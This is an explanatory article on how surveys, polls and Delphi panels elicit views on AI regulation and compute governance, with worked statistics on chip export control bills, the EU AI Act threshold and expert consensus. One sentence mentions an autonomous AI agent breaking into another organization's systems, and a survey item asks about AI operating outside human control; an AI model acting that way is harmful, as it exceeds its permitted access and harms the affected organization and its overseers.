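# How experts and the public are asked about the future of AI regulation and compute governance

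## What is being asked, and of whom

Governments, research institutes and polling organizations use expert surveys, forecasting exercises, workshops and opinion polls to ask people about the future of artificial intelligence regulation. These are all forms of elicitation, meaning structured procedures for drawing out people's judgments as numbers, choices or stories.

AI regulation means the rules that public authorities make for AI, such as laws, executive orders and licence requirements. Researchers often use a wider term, AI governance, which also includes standards and the practices of private companies. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centers that supply it. Compute governance means the rules that apply to compute, and a good deal of recent polling and legislation concerns it.

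### Three kinds of question

A preference question asks people what should happen. For example, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports on an online poll of 1,023 likely voters about three bills then before Congress, conducted on June 18, 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, a US nonprofit. In the poll, 66% supported one of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, and 13% opposed it. This result shows legislators what voters would like, but not whether Congress will pass the bill. A respondent could support it while feeling sure that it will never get out of committee.

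Forecast questions ask respondents what will happen and how likely it is. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2030. Among the experts, it was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Unlike a preference, a forecast can be checked against events, but the criteria have to be written down beforehand. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. Whether this counts as restricting an initial release on safety grounds depends on the question's detailed criteria.

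In a scenario question, respondents consider a possible future and say what it would be like or what would follow from it. For its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, built four futures for 2035 by combining two uncertainties: whether a few actors or dozens can build the most advanced AI, and whether countries share rules or run competing ones. "Regulated Bipolarity", for instance, has few builders and shared rules. Respondents ranked the four futures from most stabilizing to most destabilizing, which they could do without thinking any of them likely.

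Answers about a single policy, such as a binding international treaty on AI, can differ widely depending on whether people are asked if it is desirable or if it is likely. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) asked a panel of European AI experts in 2024 about the statement that treaties or international bodies will have established robust global AI governance by the end of the decade. Of those who answered, 86% (18 of 21) called this desirable or very desirable, and 28% (6 of 22) called it likely or very likely. Since the same panel answered both questions, at least 12 panelists wanted the outcome and did not expect it.

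CFR asked its own respondents to rate how likely it is that a legally binding treaty on frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) will be in force by 2035, with a verification or enforcement mechanism comparable to international nuclear safeguards. This is stricter than the European statement, which a UN body without inspectors might satisfy.

The same respondents also rated what would change if a binding treaty or framework came about within three years. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that more than 70% expected more coherent governance and 43% expected the ability to build frontier AI to become more concentrated. The 43% surprised Brandt and Segal, who suggest that respondents may have been thinking of Cold War arms control, in which treaties kept down the number of states with nuclear weapons.

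The same person can, without contradiction, want a treaty, think it unlikely, and believe it would leave advanced AI in fewer hands. A minister would therefore be misreading the panel by taking the 86% as a prediction or the 28% as opposition.

Policymakers have uses for all three kinds of answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and staff revised, points out that policymakers can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that probability. It adds that defense planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. And two people who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because they weigh security against innovation differently, which no forecast can settle.

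### The rules on compute

Compute attracts regulators because it relies on physical chips, which come from few suppliers and can't be copied the way software can. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Survey questions about compute mostly concern four policy tools.

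Chip export controls ban the sale of certain chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries, or require a licence to sell them there. The US currently allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of next-generation Blackwell chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

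Tracking and reporting duties are meant to catch chips that smugglers divert after a legal sale. The Chip Security Act would require some way to check where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. The industry's trade association has called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's people told him they could do it, though never in writing.

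None of these three bills was law on December 9, 2026, but all three are in the House's final version of the annual defense bill. In *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), The Business Times expected Congress to pass the defense bill within days. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote that week and that the package included a softened version of the MATCH Act.

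Training-compute thresholds take the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of how capable, and therefore how risky, it may be. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The EU has since delayed some of the Act's duties through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which was final by the time Brookings published *A Summer of AI Summits Reveals a Widening US-China Divide*. The European Commission's original 2025 proposal delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the threshold.

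Restrictions on data centers apply to the buildings and their power supply, usually through permits. The first statewide restriction in the US is in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on July 14, 2026 that pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. The order has no fixed end date and runs until the state finishes an environmental study (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026), though ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) gave the length of the pause as up to a year. In early December a stricter bill was on its way to the governor, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center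 Politics* (2026) counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers by July, but towns and counties had enacted most of the restrictions in force.

The legal detail matters for interpreting the polls. In its June release, the AI Policy Institute described the AI OVERWATCH Act as strengthening congressional oversight of chip exports. The bill in the December package would ban a class of sales for 18 months. Many of the 66% may support both, but supporting oversight is different from supporting a ban.

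### Who answers, and why officials ask

The people who answer fall into five rough groups. Technical experts build or study AI systems. Policy researchers work on law, security or international relations at universities and think tanks. Officials write and enforce the rules. Forecasters have a good record of predicting things but may have no special knowledge of AI. The public has to live with the results of the rules and elects some of the officials.

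In practice the groups overlap. Of the 232 CFR respondents who gave their field, 28% named international relations or security studies and 17% AI or computer science; 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. It makes sense to ask these people about a treaty, but they are less obviously the right people to judge how many companies will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and only 39% rated their familiarity with the technical side at four or five out of five. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people and 29 took part, including academics, think-tank staff and officials of the European Commission and Parliament. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The panelists did not see regulation as much of a threat to innovation, which Ojanen and colleagues suspect was partly due to the make-up of the panel. Some studies, such as the Institute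 for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), target people in or near government.

Officials want these answers largely because laws take years to make and the technology keeps changing in the meantime, which scholars call the pacing problem. A related difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, is that nobody can see a technology's risks clearly until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to change. Asking people about the future is one way to start preparing earlier.

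In the European panel, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI will develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5% of CFR's respondents expect domestic institutions to keep up. But one European panelist called the lag "an old argument and not universally true", arguing that a law that avoids naming particular technologies can set out values that later inventions have to meet.

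The Chip Security Act is a fair test of the complaint. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the tracking duty. If the defense bill becomes law this December with that deadline intact, the department could impose the duty as late as December 2027, more than two and a half years after lawmakers introduced the act in May 2025. Nvidia works faster. In March 2026, with H200 sales to China stalled by regulatory uncertainty, it moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips, CNAS reports.

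Survey results go out of date for the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology launched its survey on April 30, 2026, just after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared, and closed it just before an incident in which an autonomous AI agent broke into another organization's systems. The answers might have been different if the survey had run a few weeks earlier or later, so it helps to check when a survey was open before reading its percentages.

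### Reading the numbers

Most of these studies use an agreement scale or a similar one. Respondents read a statement and pick a point, commonly from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The five points can also run from very unlikely to very likely, or from very undesirable to very desirable. The points have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, so many researchers prefer the median to the average.

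The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The interquartile range runs from the answer a quarter of the way up to the answer three quarters of the way up, and it shows how much people differ. When the European panel on global AI governance rated probability, one person chose 1, seven chose 2, eight chose 3, five chose 4 and one chose 5. The median is 3, and the interquartile range is 2 to 4. For desirability, the median is 5 and the range is 4 to 5, so the panelists nearly agreed on what was desirable but differed more on what was probable.

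A median can also mislead when opinion is split. CFR's respondents placed the future spread of frontier AI on a scale from 0 to 100, and their scores clustered towards the two ends. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so a single middle figure would describe few of them.

A sample is the set of people who answer on behalf of a larger population. It rarely matches that population, so pollsters use weighting, which counts some answers more and others less until the sample has the right proportions. If women are half the population but 40% of the sample, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times (50 divided by 40) and each man's about 0.83 times (50 divided by 60). The AI Policy Institute weighted its chip poll by gender, race, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting corrects only for the traits it uses, so if people who answer online polls about AI differ from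 other voters in some other way, the results will still reflect that difference.

The margin of error says how far a percentage may be off merely because chance decided who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample, in which every member of the population has the same chance of selection, the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share who gave the answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence: if a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters usually quote it for that case. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

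With 1,023 respondents, the formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, but the AI Policy Institute reports 3.9. Weighting probably explains the difference, because a sample in which some answers count more than others has a larger margin of error, as a smaller sample would (the design effect). With either margin, the gap between 66% support and 13% opposition is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

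The margin-of-error formula has little meaning for an expert panel. For 22 people it gives about 21 points, but those 22 are the people who answered an email, not a random sample from a list of all European AI experts.

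## Expert surveys answered once

Nobody keeps a list of all AI experts, so researchers who want to survey them must first decide who counts as one. They then recruit people, have each fill in a questionnaire once, and combine the answers. Unlike members of a Delphi panel, respondents don't get a second round in which to see the others' answers and reconsider their own. This makes the method cheap and quick, but the researchers' choices at every step can affect the result.

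### Who counts as an expert

Publications are the most clear-cut test of who counts as an expert. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at the top machine-learning conferences. Another team could apply the same rule and arrive at much the same list. But the rule leaves out the lawyers and officials who write AI policy, as well as engineers who build AI systems but don't publish.

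In a 2024 survey, Pew Research Center defined experts more broadly, as people in the US whose work or research shows expertise in AI or a related field. It surveyed 1,013 of them, and their answers varied with where they worked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. In a sample of only these two groups, the share with little or no confidence would be 56% if academics outnumbered company employees four to one, and 43% if the ratio were reversed.

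Surveys can also identify experts by job title. For *Snap Poll 24 Report*, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2026) tried to contact every international relations scholar employed at a US college or university. The poll was about the Iran war, not AI, but it shows that researchers can try to survey a whole profession when its members work in departments that publish staff lists. People who work on AI policy are harder to list because they are spread across companies, ministries, think tanks and law schools, and many do it only part of the time.

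Surveys about AI policy tend to recruit participants through networks. CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, an international group of foreign policy institutes. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, which recruited through professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). The institute sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes, and 111 people completed it.

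Of those 111, 87% had served in the US government or still did. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a researcher from the Forecasting Research Institute, which advised on the questionnaire, said at the launch that her organization had found this group very difficult to reach. Recruiting through networks is probably the only way to reach them. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting sample may contain too many people who already think AI is an important policy issue. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

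### Two sliders from 0 to 100

The CFR survey ran from April 30 to June 16, 2026, and drew 362 responses. Of these, 237 covered all the sections and 119 covered only the first two, so about a third fewer people answered the later questions on treaties and standards than the opening ones.

The CFR survey opened with two sliders about 2035, one for each of the uncertainties behind its four futures. The first ranged from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens. The second ranged from common, enforced rules for all major countries to a competing framework in each country. After each slider, respondents rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident".

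The slider scores look more precise than they are, because only the ends of each slider had a stated meaning. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a 50 on the first slider meant, say, six builders or fifteen.

Respondents largely agreed on governance. On a scale where 100 is full coherence, the mean score was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% scored below 50, and 52% scored below 30. Brandt and Segal describe a single cluster around 30 with a modest tail towards coherence, so the mean is slightly above the median and either is a fair summary.

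Respondents saw a scale with full coherence at 0, which Brandt and Segal reversed for publication. On the original scale the mean would be 68 and the median 71. The reversal doesn't change the finding, but anyone who repeats the questionnaire and compares raw scores with the published ones could mistakenly report a large change of opinion.

Brandt and Segal summarize the result as more than 80% expecting governance to be fragmented, which is a bit stronger than what people answered. A respondent who answered 40 expects the world to get almost halfway to common, enforced rules for all major countries, which would be a big change from today. The 52% who answered below 30 are better evidence of pessimism.

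### When answers have two peaks

On the first slider, about who will be able to build frontier AI, 46% of respondents scored on the concentrated side and 54% on the diffused side, with few near the middle. Brandt and Segal think the two camps hold incompatible views of the technology. One expects scaling laws to hold, meaning that more data, larger models and more computing power will keep improving performance, so frontier AI will stay expensive. The other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper. Brandt and Segal also acknowledge that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently, so some of the disagreement may be only about words.

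The split matters for compute governance because rules on chips and data centers can cover nearly everyone who builds frontier AI if it keeps needing enormous numbers of chips. If frontier AI becomes cheap to build, those rules will cover fewer and fewer developers.

A mean would hide this division. Suppose five people score 15 and five score 85. The mean is 50, an outcome that none of them expects. If one person then moves from 85 to 15, the mean drops to 43, which looks like a small shift in opinion even though a tenth of the group has changed sides. The median is even more misleading when the camps are nearly equal. With six people at 85 and five at 15, the median is 85, but it drops to 15 if one of the six switches.

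Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The answers clustered towards both ends, and the middle half ran from 15% to 75%, so the median of 33% gives the misleading impression that most respondents were moderately worried. For results like these, it is better to publish the whole distribution, or at least the share of respondents in each group.

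### How the age of the sample decides the majority

The 54% majority for diffusion also depends on the respondents' ages. Brandt and Segal report what share of each of three age groups expected concentration. The last column below shows an invented alternative sample, with 40% in each of the two younger groups and 20% in the oldest.

| Age | Respondents | Expect concentration | Share of these respondents | Alternative share |
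|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 49 | 65 | 61% | 29% | 40% |
| 50 to 64 | 64 | 53% | 29% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% | 42% | 20% |

Adding up the 224 people as they are gives the published figure:

(0.61 × 65 + 0.53 × 64 + 0.32 × 95) / 224 ≈ 0.46

With the alternative shares, the result is

0.40 × 0.61 + 0.40 × 0.53 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.52

The majority in the example now expects concentration, although nobody has changed their mind. If the two younger groups are the same size, this happens whenever people aged 65 and over make up less than 28% of the sample.

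The 40/40/20 mix is no more correct than the actual one. Pollsters can weight a sample of voters to match the ages of the electorate, but there is no census of people who understand AI and world order to weight this sample against. Only 1% of the respondents who gave their age were under 35, and those two or three people are too few for weighting to help much. Age may also be a proxy for something else, such as how closely people work with AI. The sensible conclusion is that this group of experts split roughly in half, and that which side had the majority depended on who happened to respond.

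### Events that would change the estimates

CFR next listed seven events and asked how much each would shift the two estimates if it happened within three years. More than 60% of respondents thought that the nationalization of a leading AI lab, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI. Fifty-three percent thought a war or acute crisis between the US and China would also do so, and the same share thought it would fragment governance. A majority (54%) expected protests against AI to have minimal effect on who can build frontier AI, though 44% thought protests would make governance more coherent.

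One event was a compute coalition in the Global South, which more than 65% of respondents said would spread frontier capability. In the questionnaire, the coalition shares computing infrastructure and also "begins training frontier-class models" independently of the US and China. Since the event includes a new frontier developer, it is unsurprising that most respondents saw it as diffusion. Those who didn't may have reasoned that one more developer still leaves only three or four. It remains unknown how much shared computing infrastructure would achieve by itself and how likely respondents thought such a coalition was.

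The treaty item had a different weakness, in that respondents rated the effect of "a binding international AI treaty or governance framework" without being told what it would contain. Some may have pictured a cap on the number of frontier labs, and others a deal to share access to chips. Brandt and Segal suspect that the 43% who foresaw concentration were picturing a cap.

Answers to "what if" questions are also easy to misreport. Respondents rated each event separately, assuming it had happened. Over 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and over 70% thought the same of a treaty. Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% call a serious accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents never chose the most likely trigger.

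Brandt and Segal's wording also differs from CFR's questionnaire on a multiple-choice question about how new development pathways for the Global South might emerge. They report that 64% say this would take a fundamental shift in how developers build AI, away from models that need huge amounts of data, energy and compute. The closest option in the questionnaire is AI becoming "a general-purpose technology accessible at low cost". Respondents could choose that and still expect vast data centers whose owners sell access cheaply. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to build its own computing capacity.

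### Rankings, points and missing answers

Unlike sliders and agreement scales, rankings force people to set priorities. To combine the rankings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave three points to a respondent's first choice, two to the second, one to the third and none to the rest, then averaged each option's points across respondents. The final order can depend on how many points each place is worth. If 30% of people rank option A first, 50% rank option B second, and neither option gets points from anyone else, A averages 0.9 and B averages 1.0, so B ranks higher. If a first choice were worth four points, A would average 1.2 and rank above B.

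They also reported the share of people who put each option in their top three. This avoids having to decide how many points each rank is worth, but it counts a first place and a third place as equal. Everyone saw the options in the same order, so those near the top of the list may have had a slight advantage.

Another of their questions asked respondents to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. AI with software and cybersecurity got 22 points on average, and each of the other five was within two points of an even share. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues checked whether these nearly even averages came from opposite preferences cancelling out, and found that most respondents had spread their points widely.

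Missing answers can distort a result more than the choice of formula. According to the survey's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions, which is about 34 people, or 31% of all 111 respondents. It also includes the 16% whose risk estimate fell in the same range as their limit. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit, which is a reasonable view for an official to hold, but the headline figure excludes it.

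### Economists on chip export controls

The Clark Center, an economics center at the University of Chicago, regularly polls a standing panel of prominent US economists. Its *Chip War* covers a poll on export controls, which the panel answered after the US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Of the 45 panelists, 41 responded. Unlike the CFR respondents, they answer under their own names, and the center publishes their comments.

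The first statement was that US controls on advanced semiconductor technology and equipment will contribute substantially to keeping the US dominant in the industry over the next ten years. A majority, 57%, answered "uncertain", and more of the rest disagreed than agreed. On whether the controls will substantially raise China's presence in the industry, 63% agreed or strongly agreed, 33% were uncertain and 4% disagreed.

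These percentages don't count heads. Each panelist states a confidence from 1 to 10 along with the answer, and the Clark Center's *Methodology* gives the rule for combining them:

weighted share of an answer = sum of the confidence scores of those who gave it / sum of the confidence scores of everyone who responded

If one member of a four-person panel agrees with confidence 9, two are uncertain with confidence 3 each, and one doesn't respond, the weighted result is 60% agreement (9 out of 15) and 40% uncertainty. The center's unweighted charts include people who didn't respond in the total, so they would show 25% agreement, 50% uncertainty and 25% no answer.

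Weighting by confidence makes sense if the people who feel sure know more, and on this topic some of them probably do. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale wrote that her research on semiconductors had changed her mind, and that past controls had slowed China down. It would be odd to give her answer the same weight as that of a colleague who has never studied the industry. But some people are more confident than others about everything, and the formula gives their answers more weight too. It is also unclear what a high confidence score means when the answer is "uncertain", since it could reflect a firm belief that nobody can know.

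The comments show that the wording shaped the votes. The Clark Center defines a "substantial" effect as one large enough to make a difference that matters, and Anil Kashyap of Chicago called that a high bar. David Autor of MIT argued that the important restriction is on chip design software and lithography machines, not on the chips. The statement covered both, so he could not vote on them separately.

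The statement about China made a causal claim, which is easy to overlook when reading the 63% figure. Goldberg said that China might dominate the industry despite the controls, not because of them. Kashyap expected China's presence to grow anyway. Neither comment supports the statement, because neither attributes China's growth to the controls.

The clearest result came from a third statement, which said that in ten years historians will judge the current US use of sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs in critical sectors to have substantially improved the median American's welfare. On this statement, 66% disagreed and 14% strongly disagreed. This is weak evidence about chip controls, because the statement bundles them with tariffs. Ivan Werning of MIT, for example, called the broader protectionist policy mistaken but saw a geopolitical case for some narrow measures in critical sectors.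 In comments published by the Clark Center, several panelists added that nobody will ever know how Americans would have fared without the policies.

### Agreement on vague statements

In an older survey, experts agreed on nearly everything. In April and May 2023, before the EU had settled its AI Act, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. AGI labs are companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). The team chose the experts individually, based on their publications and positions, and admits that it was probably biased towards people it knew.

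The survey received 51 responses, a rate of 55%, which is high for this kind of survey. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a given statement and 4.6% disagreed. All but one of the 50 statements had majority support, and 98% of respondents agreed that labs should have outsiders audit their models and should test them for dangerous capabilities.

The other 41 experts did not respond, which leaves some doubt about these figures. If only half of them would have agreed with a typical statement, agreement among all 92 would have been about 70% instead of 85%. That would still be a large majority, so nonresponse alone is unlikely to explain the consensus.

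The wording explains more of the agreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that people would have agreed less if the abstract statements had specified exactly how to carry out each practice. The statements also didn't say when labs should start, so one person may have been thinking of next year and another of the period just before AGI. The researchers defend the vagueness as useful for finding out which ideas have broad support before anyone works out the details.

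Two of the statements concerned compute. One was that labs should increase the compute for their largest training runs only gradually, and the other was that they should register training runs above a certain size with an appropriate state actor. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the statements averaged 1.2 and 1.1, below the overall average of 1.39. Schuett and colleagues deliberately didn't specify the state actor, and they speculate that respondents weren't sure which one would be appropriate.

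The statement also didn't say how much computation should trigger registration. Someone who would start registration at 10²⁵ operations, the EU's figure, and someone who would start it at a hundred times that could both strongly agree, although the second would exempt many of the models that the first wants to register. Some of the experts met for a workshop during the survey period, and one question they wanted researchers to work on was how to define such thresholds.

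Lab employees supported the 50 practices more strongly overall than academics did, with an average of 1.54 against 1.16. But they were less supportive of notifying a state actor before releasing a powerful model, at 0.5 against 1.5 for academics. With 25 people from labs and 13 from academia, this second difference was not statistically significant, though it is consistent with companies liking good practices in general and being less fond of those that involve the government.

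The 2026 national security survey had less on compute rules, but it asked some experts to choose between forms of regulation. Among the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity section, 93% favored some regulatory standard for AI-related cyber risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues got that figure by adding up three answers: 36% wanted federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector, 31% wanted sector rules only, and 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. If they had asked only whether there should be a standard, they would have had another near-unanimous result without learning which kind of standard the experts preferred.

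## Delphi panels: questioning experts in rounds

In the Delphi method, an organizer sends a panel of experts a questionnaire, reports back how the group answered without revealing who gave which answer, and then asks again. This lets the experts find out why they disagree, which respondents to a one-off survey never learn.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed Delphi early in the Cold War to forecast military and technological advances, particularly Soviet ones. Vicente Oliva (2026) explains in *The art in policy Delphi practice* that face-to-face meetings of experts had often failed because of hierarchy and group pressure. Khodyakov (2023) writes that people often use Delphi results in place of evidence that doesn't exist, as is usually the case with the future of AI rules.

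### Rounds, feedback and convergence

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method. Panelists give their opinions individually, and the organizer passes them on without names. Between rounds, the panel receives controlled feedback, usually a statistical summary of the previous answers. At the end, a statistic such as the median represents the group's opinion.

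Suppose a panel must predict when the EU will first require location checks on exported AI chips. In the first round, the answers run from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2032. The organizer reports the median and the middle half of the answers, and asks anyone far outside that range to explain. The person who answered 2045 writes that no EU agency could run the checks. In the second round, panelists who hadn't thought of this may choose a later year, and the person who raised it may choose an earlier one.

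The standard procedure continues the rounds until the answers are fairly stable. In practice, organizers seldom repeat the questions more than once or twice, according to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), and they often ask for a single number without written reasons.

Dalkey reports that in most cases the answers drew closer together from round to round. This is hard to interpret because the panelists may have learned from each other, or some may have given in to the majority. People can feel pressure from a published median even when they are anonymous. Dropout can also make the answers converge. If 12 of 20 panelists agree with a statement and four of the eight dissenters don't come back, agreement rises from 60% to 75% even though nobody has changed their mind.

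In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and had not been scientifically validated. He recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal aid to thinking.

### From consensus to disagreement

Convergence is even less useful when the question is what a government should do, because no later event will show who was right. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a variant for such questions, the Policy Delphi. It is meant to bring out the strongest opposing views on an issue for policymakers to consider, according to the reference chapter *The Delphi Technique*. Turoff recommended mixed panels. If the panel is still split in the final round, the split counts as a finding.

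Many Policy Delphis report levels of consensus anyway, but they don't share a definition of it. Vicente Oliva, who reviewed 164 of them, found that some researchers accept 51% agreement while others want 75% or 80%. Some recommend fixing the threshold when designing the study, but organizers often find it more convenient to wait until they have tabulated the first round. Waiting is risky because by then they can see which threshold would turn a result they like into a consensus.

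### A European panel on AI rules

Ojanen and colleagues ran what is, to their knowledge, the first Policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself. They tested their questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023 and emailed invitations to 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 answered the second. Only 12 answered both, so 29 people took part in total, or 14% of those invited.

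Academics and staff of think tanks and other nonprofits made up about two thirds of each round. Each round included five officials, too few to represent officials in general, and almost nobody from industry.

The first round dealt with broad developments and the second with particular policies. The panel agreed most clearly on enforcement. Twelve of 18 panelists said that enough resources for the authorities were "very important" for keeping the EU's AI rules up to date as the technology changes. One wrote, "We need very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise." Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products before they have to comply fully with the law, came last of six options, although the EU increasingly relies on them to keep its rules flexible.

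### Wanting a policy and expecting it

In the first round, panelists gave eight statements two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how probable the development was and one for how desirable. Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the two the desirability-probability gap. The last column below shows the average desirability minus the average probability.

| Statement, shortened | Probability | Desirability | Gap |
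|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance through treaties or international bodies by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 | +1.47 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU AI governance | 2.82 | 4.14 | +1.32 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.09 | 3.95 | +0.86 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 | +0.68 |
| Severe restrictions on larger and more capable models, for safety, in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 | +0.65 |
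| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 | +0.60 |
| EU rules hinder innovation and drive companies abroad | 2.64 | 1.86 | −0.78 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 | −2.51 |

The subtraction is rough because a 4 for "likely" and a 4 for "desirable" measure different things, so the order of the gaps means more than their exact size.

The global governance statement, which 86% wanted and 28% expected, has the largest positive gap. Responses from the second round may help explain it. The statement gave the UN as an example of how such governance might come about, but when the panel later rated five forums for global cooperation on AI, the UN system came last, with an average of 2.79 out of 5. Existing international agreements and processes, such as those of the OECD and the Council of Europe, averaged 3.58, but only 58% called them important.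 Nearly all the panelists wanted robust global governance but they disagreed about where it should come from, so a lack of political will may not be the only obstacle.

Ojanen and colleagues offer a broader explanation, arguing that talk of an AI race limits the policies people regard as realistic, because the more desirable ones might mean losing the race. They also point to the familiar problem that long-term rules have short-term political drawbacks. The ratings are compatible with both explanations but can't show which matters more. The panelists' written comments are probably better evidence on this.

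Some gap between desirability and probability is normal. In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) asked an earlier Delphi panel to rate the desirability and probability of 52 ways of dealing with AI's ethical problems. The averages were 3.99 and 3.21, a gap of 0.78. By comparison, the European panel's gaps on the AI Office and the AI Act are ordinary, and only those on global governance and citizen participation stand out.

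### What counts as consensus

Ojanen and colleagues took their thresholds from a 2014 article by Meskell and colleagues in the journal *Nurse Researcher*. Agreement above 80% is high consensus, above 70% medium, and above 60% low. Anything less is no consensus. To get the percentage, they look for the two neighboring points on the scale that together drew the most answers:

agreement = the largest value of (share choosing k + share choosing k + 1), for k = 1 to 4

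When rating the probability of global governance, seven of 22 people chose "unlikely" and eight chose "neutral". Together they make up 68% of the group, so the study reports low consensus on "neutral to unlikely".

A panel can reach that level with little agreement. If 22 people split 7, 8 and 7 between "unlikely", "neutral" and "likely", they also score 68%, even though equal numbers think the event is likely and unlikely. When most people avoid the ends of the scale, as is common with uncertain questions, the panel will almost always reach "low consensus".

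The rule had its oddest result on the statement that governments will severely restrict larger and more capable models because of safety concerns. Nine of the 22 panelists called this unlikely and nine were neutral, so the study combined the two groups and reported high consensus, at 82%. Only 10 panelists (45%) thought the restrictions unlikely to any degree, including one who called them very unlikely. A neutral answer could mean "about even odds" or "I have no idea", and neither is a prediction that the restrictions won't happen.

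Ojanen and colleagues write that the experts thought such restrictions rather unlikely, which fits the average of 2.68 but leaves out how many people took no side. Ojanen and colleagues also treat the lack of concrete restrictions since then as confirming the panel's view, but they published this in December 2025, before the US government acted against two released Anthropic models in June 2026.

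Asked whether such restrictions would be desirable, 48% said yes, 29% were neutral and 24% said no. Under the rule, neutral answers are grouped with "desirable" ones and the result is labeled low consensus. This label hides the kind of split that a Policy Delphi is meant to find.

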